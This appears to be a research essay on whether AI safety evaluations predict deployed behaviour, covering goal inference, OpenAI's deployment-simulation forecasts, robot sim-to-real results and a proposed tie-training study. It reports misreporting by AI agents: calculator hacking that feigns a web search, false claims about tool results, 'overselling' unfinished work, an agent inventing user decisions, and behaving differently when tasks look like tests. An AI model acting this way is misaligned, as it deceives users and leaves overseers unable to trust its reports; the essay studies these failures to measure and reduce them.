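The researchers tested whether behaviour is portable across descriptions. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games and recorded the choices of several language models while varying the payoffs. They used some of the descriptions to fit a regression that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs alone. They then applied it to a held-out description and compared it with a regression fitted directly to that description. If behaviour is portable, the two should match except for sampling error.

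The mismatch, measured by total variation distance (0 when two distributions are identical, 1 when they don't overlap), averaged 0.349 over four models and all seven games. The average was 0.052 for choices between lotteries but 0.525 for both the dictator game and a game about trust. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326, though it increased the mismatch in the ultimatum game.

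These figures probably overstate the problem. The calculation sorts predictions into 20 bins, so a small shift into the next bin counts as much as a large one, and sampling error alone can produce some mismatch. By a more familiar measure, the transferred regression's prediction errors were larger by an average of 0.03 on a logarithmic scale without step-by-step reasoning and 0.01 with it, or roughly 3% and 1% if the logarithms are natural. The wording still influenced choices, since adding it to the payoffs as a predictor explained a further 7.6% of the variation without step-by-step reasoning and 3.4% with it.

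For Premise 4, the test is useful mainly for finding failures. If an agent behaves differently when a task looks like a test, and that appearance doesn't affect the payoff, its behaviour is not portable. Researchers could detect this by including descriptions that resemble real use. But passing the test does not show that an agent has the right goal, because goal misgeneralization often involves a new problem, and portability covers new presentations of familiar ones. In CoinRun, for example, the coin's position affects the payoff, so it belongs to *x*. An agent that always runs right could behave identically against every background and still miss the coin.

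### Agents that do not maximize utility

The theorem assumes a perfect maximizer, but real agents make mistakes, which usually makes them harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues model an agent that reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than some margin λ. To rule out a decision, an observer must then show that another decision's worst-case advantage exceeds λ instead of zero. With a margin of 0.1, the share of training patients with a blood pressure of 1 would have to exceed 73%, up from 67%, before the observer could rule out treatment 0.

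They also relax the assumption that the agent's model is exactly right. If its probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, their random search over possible models gives bounds of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for an exact model. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9.

Errors also make it harder to infer what an agent wants. An agent that chooses treatment 0 may want patients to recover but be mistaken about the treatment, or it may want something else and be choosing well. Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017).

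Some departures from maximization could make an agent easier to predict. Bellot and colleagues mention training an agent never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. This would help if the agent still followed the rule in new situations, but assuming that it would is also a prediction about behaviour nobody has yet observed.

### Worst cases and likely cases

A stronger objection is that the bounds don't distinguish between plausible and far-fetched internal models, as long as they fit the data. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation. An observer willing to assign probabilities can often conclude more. In the medical example, suppose the observer considers every value between 0.4 and 1.0 equally likely for treatment 1, every value between 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely for treatment 0, and the two values independent. The probability that the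 agent prefers treatment 1 is then 7/9, or about 78%.

This reduces the limit and gives benchmarks a possible role. Experiments on what networks tend to learn could help an observer judge which internal models are likely. However, the 78% comes entirely from the assumed probabilities. To use benchmark results this way, the observer would have to show that deployed agents acquire their internal models with tendencies similar to those of the networks in the experiments, which is the claim made in Premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 would then no longer be an independent check on them.

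### More environments

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments either narrows the bounds or leaves them unchanged. In an invented example, deployment will fix two variables at 1. In training, each independently equals 1 in 60% of cases, so both equal 1 in only 36%, which is too few to rule anything out. Suppose the agent also trains in an environment where developers hold the first variable at 1. Both variables then equal 1 in 60% of cases there. If decision *d* succeeds in all of those cases and *d\** in only 20% of them, the worst case for *d* is 0.6 and the best case for *d\** is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52. The observer can now rule out *d\**, even though the agent has never trained with both variables fixed.

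Knowing the causal structure can help in a similar way. If no hidden factor linked blood pressure to the outcome, and the agent's model reflected this, the success rates among patients with a blood pressure of 1 would also apply to the new patients. The agent would then choose treatment 1, because its success rate would be 100%, compared with 50% for the alternative.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, supports the case for observing behaviour in more environments. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing one expert in one environment is not enough to identify the reward, but it can be identified up to a constant from experts who pursue the same reward in suitably different environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring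 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that as few as two environments can be enough. Their algorithm chooses environments where the expert's behaviour would be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

Observing an agent in environments chosen by the observer could substantially reduce the uncertainty about its goal, but the guarantees assume that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows which features the reward depends on. The error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. An irreducible error can also remain in environments outside the set that the observer could choose from. For example, watching an agent in many CoinRun levels with different obstacles would not show whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, unless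 some of those levels also moved the coin.

An observer can also give a general agent many different tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) builds on a proof that an observer can approximately reconstruct the environment from a sufficiently capable agent's actions towards different goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where the agent lacks that competence, a reconstructed model can account for all the agent's behaviour and still be wrong. Even a good reconstruction would mainly reduce uncertainty about what the agent expects to happen, and would not reveal which goal it pursues when its instructions allow several.

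### Access to the agent's internals

The theorems apply to observers who see only behaviour, so evidence from inside a network could in principle avoid the limit. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such evidence predicts when a language model will answer correctly under changed conditions. In one of the five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the change replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign.

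The paper's best method uses an internal variable known to carry the solution on ordinary questions. The variable's value on a new question is copied into the model while it processes an old question it answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new question, it is probably still using the same mechanism, so that answer is more likely to be right. On a measure of how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, this method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84%.

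The result is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal something about how it will behave in new situations, but it concerns correct answers on tasks whose mechanisms researchers already understood at least partly. To apply the method to a goal, researchers would have to find the variable that represents it, which they do by swapping internal values between inputs on which the variable differs. For an agent that has only seen the coin at the end of the level, they would need levels with the coin somewhere else, and running the agent on those levels would already show which goal it pursues.

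## What evidence would validate a transfer claim

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts deployed behaviour is to record the prediction, release the system and compare the prediction with what the system does. This requires access to the model before release and to records of its later use, so in practice a developer has to do it. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

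Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about what a tool had returned. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. They then checked the forecasts by grading real conversations with the new model in the same way.

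OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

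The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5, and the contrast was similar for GPT-5.2. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's rates correlate with those same real rates at about 0.87. By this measure, assuming that the rates would stay the same would have worked almost as well as forecasting them.

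It is harder to predict whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that separate the two methods concern extremist content, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so the prompts could not have predicted a change either way. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16.

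For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected the simulation to be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates, but it was no better on average, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better on larger changes, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

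### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 11.0, so assuming no change from that model would have given a much closer forecast.

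A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment. Both the model and the prompts then matched the deployment, so any remaining gap came from the replay environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between their software for generating replies and the version that served users.

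Environments are harder to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and services at the time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

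But realistic sessions do not guarantee accurate forecasts. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but no real rates to compare them with, so all the accuracy figures are for ChatGPT.

### Why these results favour tests close to the target

A random sample of recent conversations contains the deployment's mix of situations, including features nobody has thought to name. So the sample supplies P\*(*z*) in the reweighting formula without anyone measuring *z*. In a confound benchmark, by contrast, researchers choose both the feature and its strength.

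The forecasts became less accurate as the conversations became less like current use. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished unfinished work. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for other kinds, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats in which such problems seldom arise.

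A mismatch in the surrounding software was apparently enough to make the simulation's forecast of calculator hacking 21 times too low, even though the simulation used the right model and nearly the right prompts. Waterbirds differs from a coding agent in the model, the inputs, the task and the kind of failure, so results on it may predict the agent's behavior even less accurately.

Replayed conversations are also hard to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. The model relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A confound benchmark built from thousands of similar hotel comparisons would probably contain obvious clues too.

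Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favours synthetic tests. They ranked models by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts, then compared this ranking with scores from Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, so an artificial test can rank finished models much as ordinary conversations do. They caution that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, more than a tendency towards serious misbehaviour.

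### Robots in simulation and in reality

In its study, OpenAI tried to predict rates. Robotics researchers have more often asked whether a simulator ranks control policies correctly, which is closer to what someone choosing a training method needs to know.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) built a virtual replica of a real space and ran the same navigation experiments in both. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, success in simulation and success in reality had a correlation of only 0.18. Tuning the settings to maximize this correlation raised it to 0.844, so the higher figure probably overstates how well the simulator predicts real-world success.

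*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision models' performance on real robots with their scores on CortexBench, a general collection of simulated tasks, and on simulations of the robots' own tasks. Real performance had a correlation of −0.475 with the CortexBench scores and 0.895 with the scores on the matched simulations. On this evidence, picking a model by its CortexBench score would have tended to produce a worse choice.

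In 2024 the SIMPLER project applied the same idea to robot arms by modelling particular real setups. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. Some recent simulators nevertheless predict real results very well. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success rates for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real trials. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because they came from fewer real trials.

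Simulators can rank policies correctly while getting their success rates wrong. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points, partly because the real plastic bin was lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock aside. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were mostly lower in simulation, by 7 to 14 points. Both papers found that comparisons between policies carried over. A developer could not have corrected the rates by applying a standard reduction, because even the direction of the error depended on the simulator.

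Some of the published correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 between real and simulated success rates for storing a marker, based on only three policies. They succeeded in 60%, 48% and 32% of real attempts and 20%, 4% and 0% of simulated ones. A simulator would rank three policies correctly by chance one time in six. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 for general tasks and 0.74 once three precision tasks are included, but these compare different tasks for a single policy. They show whether the simulator identifies the hard tasks, so they don't help in choosing between policies.

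### Rankings that change between agent benchmarks

Studies of language-model agents usually compare one benchmark with another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of six agent benchmarks found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. Rankings can also change within one benchmark. In a competition on industrial maintenance, the correlation between teams' public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for execution (13 teams). The execution figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45.

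Rankings on general benchmarks correlate somewhat more strongly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found, across eight agent benchmarks, that a subset of the tasks predicts agents' ranks more reliably than it predicts their scores. None of these comparisons includes deployment data. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to outcomes such as how often human operators override an agent.

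Correlations among finished models may also overstate how well a benchmark compares training methods, because models trained from the same starting model share most of its general ability. Differences in ability alone produced a correlation of 0.8 in the earlier formula for synthetic and real weather, where ability varied twice as much as everything else. If ability varies only half as much as everything else, the correlation falls to 0.2. A confound benchmark therefore needs evidence from different training methods applied to the same model.

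### A study of tie training in a coding agent

Such a study could test whether tie training, which adds equally good answers with random labels to the preference data, makes a coding agent less inclined to seek apparent success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes apparent-success-seeking as a general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It describes agents that stop early, claim to have finished and don't mention what they skipped. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* gives apparent success as an example of a spurious feature. In training, looking successful usually goes with doing good work, but an agent that is able to subvert oversight can look successful without doing good work.

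The essay and the forum post suggest different causes. The essay mainly blames poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. That would be a fault in the reward, whereas tie training is aimed at goal misgeneralization. The researchers would therefore need to use accurate preference labels and apply the counterfactual reward test to a sample of the agent's bad behaviour. Otherwise, tie training could fail simply because the agent had learned what its graders rewarded.

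The main outcome should be one that a judge can find in a transcript. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, defines one such outcome, overselling. An agent oversells if a reasonable user, reading only its messages, would think the work was better, more complete or better tested than the evidence in the transcript supports. In one severe case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent then wrote a file for other agents to follow, listing specific decisions the user had supposedly made.

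Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the sessions in the study's public dataset. The rates for individual models can't be compared because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. In a validation study, every trained agent would get the same tasks. The judge would not know which method produced each transcript, and people would check a sample of its verdicts, as Gabor and colleagues did for their tests of cheating.

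The researchers should also record how much work the agents complete and how often they add needless warnings. An agent that attempts nothing or hedges every sentence would rarely oversell, but it would be of little use.

A suitable tie would be two programs of equal quality with equally accurate reports, where one report is plain and the other has a polished summary and a column of check marks. An honest report and an inflated one about the same program would not be a tie, because the developers also want honesty.

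The study could compare eight versions of the agent, all trained from the same starting model.

| Version | Change to ordinary preference training | What the version helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | The starting rate of overselling |
| More pairs | Further ordinary pairs | Whether any extra data would help |
| Uninformative ties | Ties that look about equally successful | Whether ties help without a contrast in appearance |
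| Informative ties | Ties that differ in apparent success | The effect of tie training as intended |
| Selected ties | Ties on which the ordinary model has the strongest preference | Whether selection helps, as Moya and colleagues found |
| Slight preferences | Nearly equal pairs, with the better one chosen by careful review | Whether random labels are necessary |
| Aimed preferences | Pairs in which the better answer looks less successful | Whether directly opposing the shortcut works better |
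| Group DRO | Extra weight on the group of pairs with the highest loss | Whether another benchmark success carries over |

The forum post proposes both kinds of preference pair as alternatives to ties. It warns that appearances may sway reviewers choosing between nearly equal answers, which would strengthen the shortcut. Preferences aimed at a known shortcut should weaken it more per example, but developers can construct them only for features they can name and measure.

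### Predictions made in advance

Researchers would first test each version on a confound benchmark, such as the hotel task, and use the scores to predict how the versions would rank on overselling. They would publish this ranking, the outcome definition, the planned analysis and the expected effect size before anyone looks at the agents' coding sessions.

OpenAI's forecasts show why the timing matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, and these did not reliably beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and got p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the comparison, and the p-value rose to 0.047. They reported all three stages and advise against treating the last result as confirmation. Any one of these figures alone would mislead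 a reader about how well the method had done.

The test should also compare the benchmark's predictions with two baselines. The first predicts that every version will oversell as often as the ordinary one. A similar baseline, which assumed unchanged rates, was hard to beat in OpenAI's study. The second ranks the versions by their general coding scores. If either baseline predicts overselling as well as the confound benchmark does, the benchmark adds nothing to the forecast.

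### How many sessions, training runs and methods

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent sessions without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with this result, at the 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred sessions without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, and 100,000 rule out rates above 0.003%. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million sessions would require about 30 million sessions without one. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

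Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favor of a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%. The same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3 in favor of 0.05% over 0.1%.

An evaluation that separates good agents from bad ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single clean result gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the lower pair of rates. The researchers could therefore include tasks where the agent has no way to run the tests, so it must either admit this or claim a success it hasn't checked. These tasks would help distinguish the methods, but they would not show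 how often overselling happens in normal use.

Comparing two common rates also takes many sessions. If ordinary training leads to severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and tie training halves this, a study needs about 2,600 sessions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. This assumes that the sessions are independent, which they are not when they come from the same trained model. With *k* training runs per method and *m* sessions per run, the uncertainty in a method's average rate is

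$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km}}$$

where σ is how much the true rate varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. Suppose σ is 0.5 percentage points. Five runs of 2,000 sessions give a standard error of 0.26 points, and unlimited sessions from the same five runs would lower it only to 0.22. Ten runs of 1,000 sessions would bring it down to 0.21 with no additional sessions. The study should therefore spend its budget on training runs before sessions, although each run costs much more.

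Testing whether the benchmark predicts the ranking is harder still, because each method counts as one observation. If benchmark scores and overselling rates have a correlation *r* across *N* methods, an approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right)$$

With eight methods, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.94, so the benchmark could predict almost nothing or predict almost perfectly. Additional training runs would measure each method more precisely but would not add methods. The study would need about 41 methods for the lower end of the interval to reach 0.5.

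A study with eight methods should therefore rely mainly on a few specific predictions, for example that informative ties will reduce overselling more than uninformative ones. Other groups could repeat the study with different starting models and coding tasks, and an analyst could then combine the correlations.

### From realistic simulation to staged release

With five training runs per version, the study would produce 40 agents. That is too many to give to customers, but all 40 could complete replayed coding sessions with simulated tools. The researchers would include the ordinary agent's own past sessions to measure how much error the replay introduces.

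The next stage could use shadow deployment, which *REAP* (2026) describes as running candidate agents alongside the production system without showing their output to users. The candidates get real requests, but the developer has to prevent them from changing live systems. *REAP* also turns production sessions into executable tests, but it uses only conversations with a single user message, so the tests would miss overselling that builds up over a long exchange.

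In the final stage, the developer would choose a few versions that had passed its normal safety checks, such as the ordinary one and the ones trained with informative and uninformative ties. It would release several training runs of each and randomly assign a small share of sessions to them. All the versions should run at the same time. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because the company kept changing prompts and other settings. If the developer instead compared overselling before and after a switch to tie training, it could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the method.

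Outside researchers could carry out the earlier stages with open-weight models and public coding sessions. The last stage requires a developer's cooperation. Ideally, an outside group would hold the registered predictions and check the analysis.

### Tracing the effect through the agent's behaviour

Even a clear reduction in overselling would not show why it happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators must examine what agents did, because very different behaviour can produce the same final score. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or copied the fix from the project's history. Similarly, a tie-trained agent might oversell less because it cares less about appearances, because it writes shorter reports, or because it completes more of the work and has less to hide.

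The researchers could test the first explanation directly by showing each agent new pairs of equally good reports that differ only in polish. If tie training works as theorized, the preference for the polished report should weaken, and weaken most in the runs where overselling falls most. The logs should also show agents reporting failures that comparable agents concealed.

It might seem enough to combine existing studies. Moya and colleagues have shown that ties reduce a model's reliance on planted features, and someone else might show that agents with less interest in appearances oversell less. This runs into the problem that Reynolds described, that two justified steps need not add up to a justified argument. If *C₁* and *C₂* are two steps in an argument and "Warr" means that the evidence justifies a step, then

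$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

The first study's result must match the second study's starting point in kind of system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence must connect them. The hotel experiments end with a small model's preference for details such as lobby size, but the second study would start with a coding agent's preference for impressive reports.

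The steps can fail to combine even when both studies use the same agents and the same measure. Suppose 80% of an agent's measured reliance on appearances comes from favoring long reports and 20% from favoring claims of success. In ordinary agents the two rise and fall together, so agents with more reliance oversell more. If tie training removes only the tendency to favor long reports, measured reliance falls by 80%, as the first study found. But the agent oversells as much as before, even though the pattern in the second study was real. To detect this, researchers have to measure overselling in the agents that received the tie training.

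Reynolds also points out that a local study can support using a method without validating the benchmark. If a staged release showed that tie training reduced overselling, a developer would have good reason to use it, whether or not the hotel task had predicted the result. Validating the benchmark requires showing that its scores predicted which methods would work, so all 40 agents in the study would take both the benchmark and the coding tests.

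### Results that would refute the claim

Patel and colleagues set numerical thresholds for their position on agent rankings and promise to publish it as refuted if controlled experiments fail to meet them. The researchers studying tie training could likewise decide in advance, for example, that a reduction in overselling of less than a quarter is too small to matter. The claim about tie training would then be refuted if the whole 95% interval for the reduction in the staged release lay below a quarter. An interval that included both zero and a half would leave the question open.

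The proposed mechanism could be wrong even if overselling fell by half. If uninformative ties or additional ordinary pairs reduced it just as much, the contrast in appearance would not explain the drop. If overselling fell while the preference for polished reports stayed the same, some other effect of the training would be responsible. In either case, the developer could still use the method but would have less reason to expect it to work on a different shortcut.

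With so few methods, the benchmark's predictions are the hardest part of the transfer claim to refute. An observed correlation of zero across eight methods gives a confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.70, so even if the benchmark completely failed to predict the ranking in one study, it could still be moderately useful. Specific predictions are easier to refute. If the hotel task strongly favoured informative ties over uninformative ones, and the coding agents showed the opposite with little uncertainty, anyone who relied on the benchmark to choose between them would have chosen wrongly.

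Tie training might also reduce overselling in the simulation but not after release. The researchers could then replay the released agents' sessions, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. If the replay still showed a reduction, the simulated environment would explain the discrepancy. If the reduction disappeared, the requests in the original simulation had probably differed from those the released agents received.
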